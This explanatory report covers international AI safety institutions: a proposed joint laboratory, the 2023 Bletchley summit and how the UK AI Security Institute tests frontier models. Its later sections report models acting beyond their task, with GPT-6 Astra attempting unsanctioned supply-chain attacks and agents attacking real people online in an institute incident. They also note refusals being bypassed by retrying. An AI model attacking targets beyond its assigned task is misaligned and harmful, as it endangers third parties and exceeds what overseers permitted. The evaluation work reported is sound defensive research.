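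France, Germany and the Commission had earlier planned a European Frontier AI Initiative for the first quarter of 2026. The Centre for Future Generations called it the best-funded non-profit AI initiative in the world and listed what it would need, including good security and leaders with both technical and political skill. EFAI may well be the same plan, delayed and with more countries. The Commission is also running a competition, announced in February in *Turning strategy into action* (2026), to fund a single project that will train a frontier model.

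European states have more experience of sharing computers. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, and six countries are paying for LUMI-AI, an AI supercomputer that the French state-owned company Bull will build in Finland (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). In July the EU also invited bids for seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. It hopes for over €10 billion of public money, including contributions from member states, and another €20 billion from investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). Only about €1 billion was firmly committed when the bidding opened, and the chips will be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

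EFAI is the closest thing yet to a joint laboratory for AI. But it is regional, relies on private money and exists partly to strengthen Europe against its competitors. The Kenyan or Chinese government would have little more reason to trust its findings than a national institute's.

### Designing a global laboratory

Brundage would start with a few countries and companies and add more over time. He wants the United States to lead, with its close intelligence partners helping on security. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would join early because the world's chip supply depends on them. He also thinks the founders could not put off the question of China for long, given its strength in AI. Because nobody wants to go first, he suggests small, alternating steps. For example, one company assigns 1% of its computing power to the project, a second matches it, the first goes up to 3%, and so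 on. Countries could also sign pledges that bind them only once enough others have signed.

A joint laboratory is a sensible way to build trust between partners who already want to cooperate, but it does less for those who don't. Chatham House says that most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and that founding an international body is arguably harder now than it was just after the Second World War. A safety laboratory could open without either country, but it would have few frontier models to study.

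CERN's site straddles the French-Swiss border, and its legal immunities limit what either host government can demand. Similar immunities would probably be enough for a safety laboratory, but they might not protect a laboratory that held the weights of the world's most capable model, because the host would control the electricity supply and the police. Brundage allows for several sites, which would prevent any one host from controlling everything but would give thieves more places to break into. He also wants the power to decide what the computers do to be independent of where they are located. Some decisions might need the consent of many parties, and a randomly chosen group of people might make others.

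CERN's voting rule would also need changing, because members might have more reason to obstruct an AI laboratory than a particle accelerator. Brundage warns that a country with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the laboratory down while its own project caught up.

**How to secure weights and results.** Brundage observes that AI data centres are either large with weak security or secure but small. He wants the laboratory to meet the highest of RAND's five security levels for model weights. That would require better chips as well as guards and locks, because the hardware features that protect a model while it runs could not hold a full-sized one when he was writing. He also suggests dividing technical secrets among teams, so that one leaker could not reveal everything, and letting an agency such as the US National Security Agency attack the system regularly to find its weaknesses.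 Other countries might suspect the agency of using its access for other purposes, and Brundage admits that it is hard to balance security against such concerns.

A safety laboratory needs less protection if it never holds a model's weights, but it cannot always avoid holding them. Chatham House reports a worry that designing good evaluations may require the ability to copy a model, and that a copy could leak before anyone had tested it properly.

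Neither kind of laboratory could publish everything, as CERN does, because some findings would help people defeat safeguards. Brundage would keep weights secret and be open about most other things, partly because outside experts find mistakes and partly because a secretive project would look like an attempt to win a race. His idea of dividing up technical secrets would reduce that openness, and he says the laboratory might have to abandon the idea if it made outsiders too suspicious.

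Several leading companies have promised selected researchers access to their models. Chatham House doubts that these promises will mean much unless regulation backs them. It cites the aerospace industry, where the law requires companies to share safety information. A laboratory without inspection powers would depend on its member states to pass such laws.

Brundage relies more on self-interest. A company might join because it feared that governments would otherwise regulate it out of existence or nationalise it. Chipmakers and builders could expect large orders, and a few people would join because they thought it was right. He would also have companies test one another's models, since some of the people best able to find flaws in a model work for competitors. Competition law might forbid some of this testing, so governments would probably have to grant an exemption. Fear of regulation is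 the most convincing of these motives, but only if governments look willing to regulate.

A public laboratory could not match the leading AI companies' ordinary pay for many people, let alone their exceptional offers. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. CERN's entire annual income would cover fifteen of them. Chatham House adds that researchers may not want to work somewhere that gets new models late. Holger Hoos, a professor who supports a European laboratory, nevertheless expects it to be a "beacon" for talent from all over the world. The laboratory could also let most of its scientists stay with their employers, as CERN does. University researchers would visit to use models they cannot get at home, and companies could lend engineers for a year or two, although those engineers might judge their own company's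 models too leniently.

### What a CERN-sized budget would buy

The table compares CERN's annual income of about $1.5 billion with some recent costs in AI. It converts euros at $1.14, the rate implied by *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (Associated Press, 2026). *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond* (Helenius, 2026) gives the price of LUMI-AI as €387.8 million. The research group Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending on computing for research and the cost of training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The figure for the four companies comes from *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

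| Item | Approximate cost | Years of CERN income |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI's private funding, per year | $0.18 billion | 0.12 |
| LUMI-AI supercomputer | $0.44 billion | 0.3 |
| Training Grok 4 | $0.49 billion | 0.33 |
| OpenAI's computing for research, 2024 | $5 billion | 3.3 |
| Public money sought for seven EU gigafactories | $11.4 billion | 7.6 |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, 2025 | $410 billion | 273 |

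In 2025 the four companies spent the equivalent of CERN's annual income about every 32 hours. Some of that money went on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but even a tenth of the year's spending would have been about 27 times CERN's annual income.

A CERN-sized budget of $1.5 billion a year would cover three training runs at Grok 4's cost. But Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive runs was growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If that continued, an equally ambitious run in mid-2026 would cost nearly $1.2 billion, almost four-fifths of the budget. The final run is also only part of the expense. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than the final training of models it released. A laboratory with this budget might train one impressive model, but it could not stay at the frontier.

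The same money would pay for a lot of safety research. Employing 500 researchers and engineers at a full cost of $500,000 each would cost $250 million a year, and buying a new machine the size of LUMI-AI every second year would add about $220 million a year. That leaves roughly $1 billion for running costs, rented computing power, grants to universities and secure rooms for studying companies' models. The laboratory could train many small and medium-sized models for its own experiments. Its budget would be far larger than the UK institute's, and its main difficulty would probably be access to frontier models rather than money.

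Brundage's laboratory avoids this problem only if the companies join. One per cent of what the four companies spent in 2025 is $4.1 billion, nearly three times what CERN receives. His plan therefore depends much more on persuading a few companies than on persuading 25 finance ministries.

### Objections and replies

Safety research can make AI more capable. A better way of training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user never wanted, but also makes it more useful to criminals. Testers who work out how to get the best performance from a model have also learned how to make it perform better. Brundage proposes putting strong security in place before advancing capabilities, and restricting who can change a model's behaviour. These measures protect against theft and leaks, but they do not determine what member governments may do with the results, and Brundage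 says military use is one of the things he is least sure about. He considers separate arms-control agreements, or letting the laboratory do defensive military work, which would make it much less like CERN.

Brundage expects a joint laboratory to calm the AI race, despite the worry that it would add another competitor. Several companies now have similar models, so each fears that a delay for safety will let the others pass it. A single project with a large lead could stop to fix a problem without being overtaken. This reasoning holds if the leading companies merge their work, but if they stay outside, the laboratory becomes another competitor. Even if they join, a country outside the project could keep competing. Brundage hopes that the project's larger share of chips and talent would keep it ahead, but he concedes that a lead may not help if some level of AI is dangerous in anyone's hands.

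The objection applies most clearly to Europe. Maria Cristina Russo, a Commission research director, said that RAISE aims to outpace the United States and China, according to Science|Business. That aim is legitimate, but it makes the programme hard to present as a way of slowing a race. The objection applies much less to the safety laboratory, because it would not release competing models.

Critics also fear that a joint laboratory would draw safety researchers away from where they are most useful. Chatham House suggests that the best safety work may happen beside the people building the models, where researchers can see problems early. Researchers could avoid some of this loss by dividing their time between the laboratory and a company. The laboratory might also attract people who would never work for an AI company, and train students who would otherwise have nowhere to study advanced models.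 It is uncertain whether these benefits would outweigh the loss of researchers elsewhere, and that would depend a good deal on whether the laboratory recruited mainly from universities or from companies' safety teams.

Chatham House raises a broader doubt about what technical research can achieve. Some harms appear only when people use a model for a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications, and researchers in a laboratory may never see them. In that case, the laboratory could distract governments from regulation. This is a good reason to keep expectations modest, though it applies equally to the national institutes.

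Brundage thinks the "biggest blocker" to real support is the lack of a detailed plan, especially one that fits the interests of companies and countries. His own plan leaves open which countries would belong, whether the project would be a government agency or a non-profit, and who could sell what it invented. He compares it with the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear energy under international control, and accepts that his might fail too. He sees hope in the fact that AI began in companies rather than in a weapons programme. He also thinks its supply chain is easier to control, since only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes a machine that the most advanced chips require.

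He is probably right that vagueness has hurt the idea, because nobody can commit money or secrets to a project that might be any of three different things. But more detail would not by itself give the United States a reason to share its lead, or a company a reason to share its best model. Seven governments and their private partners have backed EFAI although its laboratory has yet to open, presumably because each expects to gain from it. The backers of a global safety laboratory could start similarly, with the countries that want one and a few companies willing to give them access, and leave the merger of the world's leading AI developers for later.

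## Why the 2023 summit did not create a global body

The International Panel on AI Safety was still only a proposal when governments met at Bletchley Park. They commissioned a single scientific report, while the United Kingdom and the United States were each setting up their own testing office. Whether this outcome was a failure depends on what the British government wanted. Before the summit, people were discussing at least three different ideas under much the same name.

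### What Britain asked for

During a visit to Washington in June 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, sought President Joe Biden's backing for an AI summit. That month the New Statesman speculated that the summit might lead to an overarching regulator and pooled international funding for AI research. Neither idea was among the five objectives that the government published on 4 September. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists these as a shared understanding of the risks, a process for working together, safety measures for companies, possible joint research on evaluation and standards, and a demonstration of how AI could be used for good. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who prepared the summit as Sunak's representative, wrote on PoliticsHome that it could not settle every question about AI but might begin a conversation.

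Sunak (2023) gave the fullest public statement of British aims six days before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He said that governments should take inspiration from the IPCC, and that he would propose "a truly global expert panel" to publish a report on the state of AI science. The countries and organisations at the summit would nominate its members. This was a kind of assessment panel, but Sunak defined it by the report it would write and did not mention a charter, a budget or a series of later reports.

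The evidence for an institute shared by several countries is much weaker. Before the summit, five people familiar with the government's plans told journalists that Sunak would use the second day to gather "like-minded countries" and company executives, and set out a roadmap for an AI safety institute. The institute would help governments evaluate the national security risks of frontier models, and might grow out of Britain's existing Frontier AI Taskforce. The five people spoke anonymously. Their description could fit a small joint laboratory owned and funded by several states, but it could equally fit a British institute that other countries used, and Sunak announced a British institute in his speech.

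He also seems to have wanted other countries to accept Britain's team as the place to test the world's frontier models. He said that the companies had trusted the UK, "uniquely in the world", with privileged access to their models, and he promised to make the institute's work available to everyone. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called the institute "the new global hub". This plan needed no treaty or foreign money, and Britain would have stayed in charge.

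Outsiders often blended these ideas. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) suggested that the UK institute might one day lead to a body like the IPCC, although the institute would test models and an IPCC-like body would review papers. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, imagined Britain leading an "IPCC-style international network and secretariat" within three years. IPPR's *UK's global AI summit risks being viewed as missed opportunity by history* repeated reports that the summit aimed to agree on a global scientific body to evaluate AI risks. Even after the summit, the Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* took Sunak's plan to be an institute developed with the United States and based in Britain. Anyone who expected one of these bodies would be disappointed, but Sunak had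 not publicly promised any of them.

### Wednesday, 1 November

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, they recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether by accident or on purpose, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. According to Clifford, they had disagreed beforehand even about what "frontier AI" meant.

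The countries were not trying to create a new organisation. On research, they resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", but gave it no members, budget or headquarters. The network was to include existing and new collaboration between two, several or many countries, so two national institutes exchanging information would fit the wording as well as a new body like CERN would. The phrase "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" appears four times in the declaration. The countries also agreed to build up their own public-sector expertise and accepted that their policies might differ.

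South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called for a new international AI body under the United Nations at the 2023 summit, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. None of the three texts from the summit includes his proposal.

In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) welcomed the UK institute and said that the United States would create its own inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. She also promised a formal partnership between the two institutes. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US institute the same day in a speech at the US embassy in London.

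### Thursday, 2 November

On the second day, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired a meeting of ministers from all the countries, and they agreed to support the scientific report. Sunak chaired a smaller meeting that day of friendly governments and AI companies about testing. Clifford told MPs a week later that China had taken part in Donelan's meeting, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records, and the government's list of countries behind the report includes China. *Harris and Sunak due to discuss cutting-edge AI risks at UK summit* (2023), an Associated Press story carried by Newsday, reported that China did not attend the second day, but that was true only of Sunak's meeting.

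At Sunak's meeting, ten countries, the EU and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the terms. Each government would make sure that outside evaluators tested the frontier models developed in its country, under its own laws. It would work with other governments that had "aligned interests" and, when it could do so safely, share results with countries where the models would be used. Shared standards would follow "in due course". The UK institute would help other countries develop their own testing capability. The governments were planning for several testers from the start, and did not name Britain as the world's testing hub.

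The scientific report was a smaller commitment than the global panel Sunak had talked about. Under the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair one report, for publication before the next summit. Academics would write it with advice from a panel of representatives from the participating countries. The report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Britain would provide the secretariat.

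Bengio's report belonged, at least at first, to one British ministry, whereas the IPCC belongs to its member governments. Clifford told the MPs that the IPCC had inspired the report, but he was careful with the comparison because there were "obviously ways in which it does not fit". In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) spoke of Bengio's "inaugural report", implying that more would follow, though the governments had agreed to only one.

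| Text | Governments | Companies | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. New Zealand joined in October 2024. | None | A shared account of the risks, and support for a loose research network |
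| Safety testing statement, 2 November | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI | Outside testing of new models, which each government would arrange for models developed in its country |
| "State of the Science" statement, 2 November | All 28 countries from the summit's declaration, Mexico and the EU | None | One scientific report under Bengio |

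Sunak and Clifford said the declaration had been signed. The two texts from 2 November are statements by the British chair recording what the participants had agreed.

Even some attendees confused the summit's texts. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed the commitment on pre-deployment testing, but none of the four is on the government's list for that session. The mistake makes the testing agreement look global, when it covered only the G7 countries, three others and the EU. Cuéllar, a co-author of the panel proposal, saw Bengio's group as a possible first step towards a permanent organisation, which suggests that he had not expected the summit to create one.

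### What the summit had the power to decide

The summit was not based on a treaty. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) described the meetings that followed as "an improvised sequence of summits" without a formal framework. More than a year after the summit, they were still recommending a small permanent secretariat. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the declaration was a communiqué and created no formal obligations. The testing agreement was also non-binding, and he accepted that a company could in theory walk away from it "tomorrow".

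The participants could therefore promise only what they already had the power to do. A government could spend its own money on an institute, a company could offer access to its next model, and Britain could pay for a report. They could not set compulsory contributions for member states, give a laboratory legal immunities like CERN's, or force a company to grant access. Those steps would need a treaty or national laws.

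They could, however, have promised to negotiate a treaty, or asked officials to draft a charter for a permanent panel in time for the next summit. The chair's summary lists eight bigger ideas that they kept for later, including putting companies' voluntary commitments on a legal footing, requiring proof that some models are safe before release, and letting governments test models during training. The list does not include a new international organisation.

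### No proposal was on the table

The best-documented reason is that the host did not ask for anything more. The objectives, Sunak's October speech and the published texts are all consistent on this. Clifford said that, if asked in the summer, the organisers "probably would have" said they would be happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. He placed the results at the upper end of their hopes. He had an interest in calling the summit a success, but the modest objectives were public two months beforehand.

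Britain asked for so little in large part because it had little time. Clifford had arrived at the technology ministry only about nine weeks before the summit. Harris confirmed her attendance on 26 October, and Gill noted that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, had still not confirmed hers. Gill also thought that Britain might be attempting too much too soon, because it had not finished its own AI policy.

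The organisers also had no finished design to adopt. The International Panel on AI Safety had left open who would govern the proposed panel and who would pay for it. The UN had only just appointed an advisory body on international AI governance, and its members were unlikely to welcome a permanent rival before they had met a few times. Nobody had written a budget or voting rules, so the twenty-eight governments might at most have agreed to a principle in those weeks.

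### The part played by the United States

Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) argued that Washington did not want to give Britain much of the leadership on AI. The timing supports this. Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit, Raimondo announced an American institute on its first day, and Harris gave her speech elsewhere, which Bloomberg said was to get more press attention. The article also quoted Raimondo telling the summit that "we will compete as nations", which was blunter than the line in her prepared text. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said the US had "cut across the summit" and called the timing insensitive.

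Officials from both countries denied any quarrel. An unnamed British official told Bloomberg that the Americans had informed Britain of their institute months earlier and had planned the announcement to coincide with the summit. An unnamed American official said the two governments had worked closely together. Emran Mian, a senior official in the British technology ministry, told MPs only that the US had confirmed its institute "shortly before the summit". Both accounts of the timing could be true if the Americans mentioned the plan early and settled it late. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) blamed the talk of Britain being "upstaged" partly on general gloom about the country.

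The anonymous British account was meant to show harmony, but if it is true, it makes American reluctance a better explanation. If Britain had known for months that Washington was planning its own institute, it had little reason to propose a shared one. The testing agreement also suited the United States, which would oversee most models because each government would take charge of those developed in its own country. Britain had little leverage to seek different terms, since its AI industry had attracted less than a tenth as much investment as America's in 2022.

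Still, there is no public evidence that Britain offered the United States a shared institute and was turned down. Sunak announced a purely British one before Raimondo spoke. American pride also cannot explain the lack of a permanent assessment panel. The United States supported Bengio's report along with everyone else, and a panel that reviewed published papers would have taken nothing away from the American institute. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* concluded that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's wish to lead, which seems about right for the idea of a British testing hub.

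### China and the security tests

Sunak invited China because he thought a serious strategy had to involve all the leading AI powers. China's attendance made some subjects impossible to discuss with everyone present. The Labour MP Darren Jones had predicted this in August, in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023). He agreed that China should come, but expected its presence to take military matters off the agenda. He saw little hope of global agreement on them anyway, because the UN was deadlocked over autonomous weapons, and he pointed out that Britain itself had at times blocked progress there.

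The most revealing tests of a frontier model depend on secrets similar to military ones. To find out whether a model can help someone plan a biological attack, evaluators need to know what a capable attacker would try. Clifford told MPs that companies lacked this knowledge of the most extreme threats and so could not test for them properly. Security agencies have it, but they share it only with close allies, if at all.

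Clifford denied that China had refused to join the testing agreement. He said the organisers had always planned a session for like-minded countries only, and called the reason "jurisdictional", because Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets. That can't be the whole reason, since people in Brazil, India and Kenya used the same American models as people in Britain, and their governments were not in Sunak's session either. Clifford's other explanation, that the session was for countries with "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation", fits the guest list better.

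Secrecy is therefore a good explanation for why testing did not become global, and it would have applied under any host. It explains less about why the other possible bodies were not created. China accepted the scientific report, so its presence was no obstacle to an assessment panel. The ten countries in the testing group already trusted one another to some extent and could have planned a joint institute without China.

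### National offices could start at once

Those ten countries lacked time. Clifford expected companies to release a new generation of models in 2024, trained with ten to a hundred times as much investment as the models behind ChatGPT. According to Clifford, Sunak thought that summer that the world was in "the calm before the storm". Governments that wanted to test the new models before release had perhaps eight months to hire people, write the tests and get the companies to cooperate.

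Britain had already done some of this. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the taskforce had spent several months recruiting from universities and industry. The taskforce had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and the government had promised to maintain the funding until the end of the decade. Three leading companies had agreed in principle to give it access to their models, and officials were negotiating the details. Clifford described these agreements as "hugely complex" because of the commercial and security secrets involved. A new intergovernmental institute would have had to restart those talks after its members had agreed where to put it and who could see the results.

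Sunak also argued on principle that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that only nation states had the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe. Someone who believes that will want a national institute even if an international one is available. The need for speed affected the scientific report too. Clifford said one worry about relying on the UN's new advisory body was that such processes usually take a long time. Britain chose Bengio partly because he was willing to finish a report within about six months.

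Speed is the most convincing explanation for the national institutes, because it would have applied even if the United States had been willing to share and China had not attended. But the need for speed was not a reason to avoid planning a permanent body. Britain could have built its institute immediately while officials from all the countries spent the next year designing a standing panel, with Bengio's report as a trial run.

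### Whether Britain wasted the chance

Some critics faulted the government's handling of the summit before it began. Alex Davies-Jones, Labour's spokeswoman on technology, complained that ministers had kept her party "in the dark" about their plans, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit*. An election was due within about a year, so a government that wanted a lasting international body had good reason to involve the opposition. IPPR, a left-leaning think tank, made a more serious complaint, warning that a summit focused on self-regulation would leave AI in the hands of a few global companies, much as governments had put off financial reform until after the 2008 crash.

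It is hard to see what Britain could have done differently on testing. A shared institute would have opened later than a national one, with no more access to models, and the Americans were probably going to build their own anyway. But Britain could have asked the governments at Bletchley Park to promise to negotiate a permanent assessment panel. All of them, including the American and Chinese governments, had just accepted that they needed a common scientific account of frontier AI. Such a promise would have been no more binding than the rest of what they agreed. Some might have refused, but there is no sign that anyone asked them.

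## How the UK institute gets access to models and tests them

The UK's AI Safety Institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months learning to evaluate advanced models before the government made it permanent on the second day of the 2023 summit. The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and its outside advisers stayed on. The government wanted the institute to keep rapid advances in AI from taking Britain and the rest of humanity by surprise.

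The institute's remit at first ran from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme risk of humanity losing control of AI completely. On 14 February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It wanted the staff to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. The daily work changed less than the new name implies. The AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) shows that it was already testing models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities nine months earlier. It has since published a study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, a subject close to its earlier concern about misinformation.

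The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million a year, compared with £100 million over two years for the taskforce. It has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers.

The institute is a directorate of a government department, so it answers to ministers. On 30 November 2026 its website named that department as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but this may be out of date, because by then Parliament had a committee overseeing a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

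### From agreement to published report

The institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. DSIT says in its annual report for 2025–26 that the institute has access agreements with the major frontier developers and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a few organisations to have two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. Earlier, in 2024, Computer Weekly reported that MPs were concerned about claims that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, although they had agreed to do so at the summit.

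No law sets a minimum testing period. The time available depends on what the company agrees to and when it plans to release the model. A three-week test is of little use if the model is released in ten days.

The kind of access matters as much as the length. Companies usually sell a model together with classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests or actions. Evaluators who test only that version cannot tell whether the model is harmless or the filters are blocking its dangerous behavior. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test of an OpenAI model with its cyber classifiers turned off.

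The institute then chooses the tests. These usually cover cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Recent incidents led the institute to test whether GPT-6 Astra would attack real targets outside a cybersecurity exercise it was supposed to complete. Other AI systems had done this, in some cases through supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the victims get from somebody else. The institute used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the surrounding computer systems, so none of Astra's actions affected anything real.

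The institute wrote evaluation software called Inspect and made it free for anyone to use. Inspect gives a model a set of tasks and the tools to attempt them, records what the model does and scores the results. Another team can run the same test on a different model with the same settings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use it. Shared software makes different institutes' results easier to compare, although testers can still disagree about how intensively to test a model.

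The institute then discusses the results with the company. In an April 2026 answer, a minister said the institute works with companies to assess their safeguards and suggest mitigations (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The company might respond by retraining the model or adding a filter.

The institute publishes some of its results. On 28 September 2026 it released a summary and a technical report on Astra, which had attempted unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The filters were off and the victims were simulated, so the result shows what Astra tries to do but not how often the version on sale would succeed. The institute publishes other findings in combined form, as in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which drew on two years of testing.

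If the company disagrees with the institute, it can release the model anyway. The institute doesn't seem to want the power to stop it. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said the institute was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. On the same day in October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asked companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He had no power to stop them from doing so.

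### Open and closed models compared

The institute needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. In July 2026 it published a comparison of two such models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains why it matters how far open models lag behind closed ones. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban users, but these controls don't apply to open models. The lag is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare before an open model can do the same things.

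The first test had 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. Of these, 18 suited a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 suited someone with one to three years' experience, 19 called for three to ten years, and 8 called for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, in each attempt.

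For the second test, the institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps to get through it, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Open model | Comparable closed model, short tasks | Lag | Comparable closed model, simulated network | Lag | Cost of one network run |
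|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | None; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months | $1.19 |

The institute concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

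The new figure describes GLM-5.2 better than it describes DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. The institute puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model that stalls halfway through a network may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or may struggle to carry out a long plan.

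The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. The network also had no defenders, which makes all the models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-protected company but should affect comparisons between them less.

A bigger uncertainty is how far open models lag now. The open models had caught up with closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had seen, and the July comparison can't show how long open models will need to match them. The British and American institutes found that Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a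 wide margin*, so the lag may well have grown again.

Safeguards barely hindered the July tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the evaluators got past refusals by retrying a few times. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek's open model cost $0.28 per task and Claude, a closed model, cost $12.50. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

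The institute usually finishes by suggesting fixes to the developer, but that would have done little good here because people had already downloaded the models. Instead, it repeated advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, that organisations should improve their basic security and use AI to defend themselves.

### How fast cyber capability is growing

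The institute also measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. If a model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take an expert an hour, its time horizon at 80% reliability is one hour. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, the horizon would grow 5.9-fold in a year, rather than 2.8-fold.

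If horizons double every 4.7 months, an open model that is 4 to 7 months behind the best models can handle tasks roughly a third to a little over half as long as they can. This lag gives defenders a real but brief advantage.

These estimates depend on how much computing the evaluators use. The February figure assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's capabilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A hostile state might spend far more on one attack than an evaluator does on one test. For its comparison of open and closed models, the institute repeated the short tasks with 20 times as many tokens and a larger set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed ones.

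### The institute's own incident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says that the evaluators had run one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, about 8%, an AI agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet without being asked to. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later.

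The evaluators gave the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, because a real attacker would have the same advantages. This makes a test more informative but also increases the risk of an accident.

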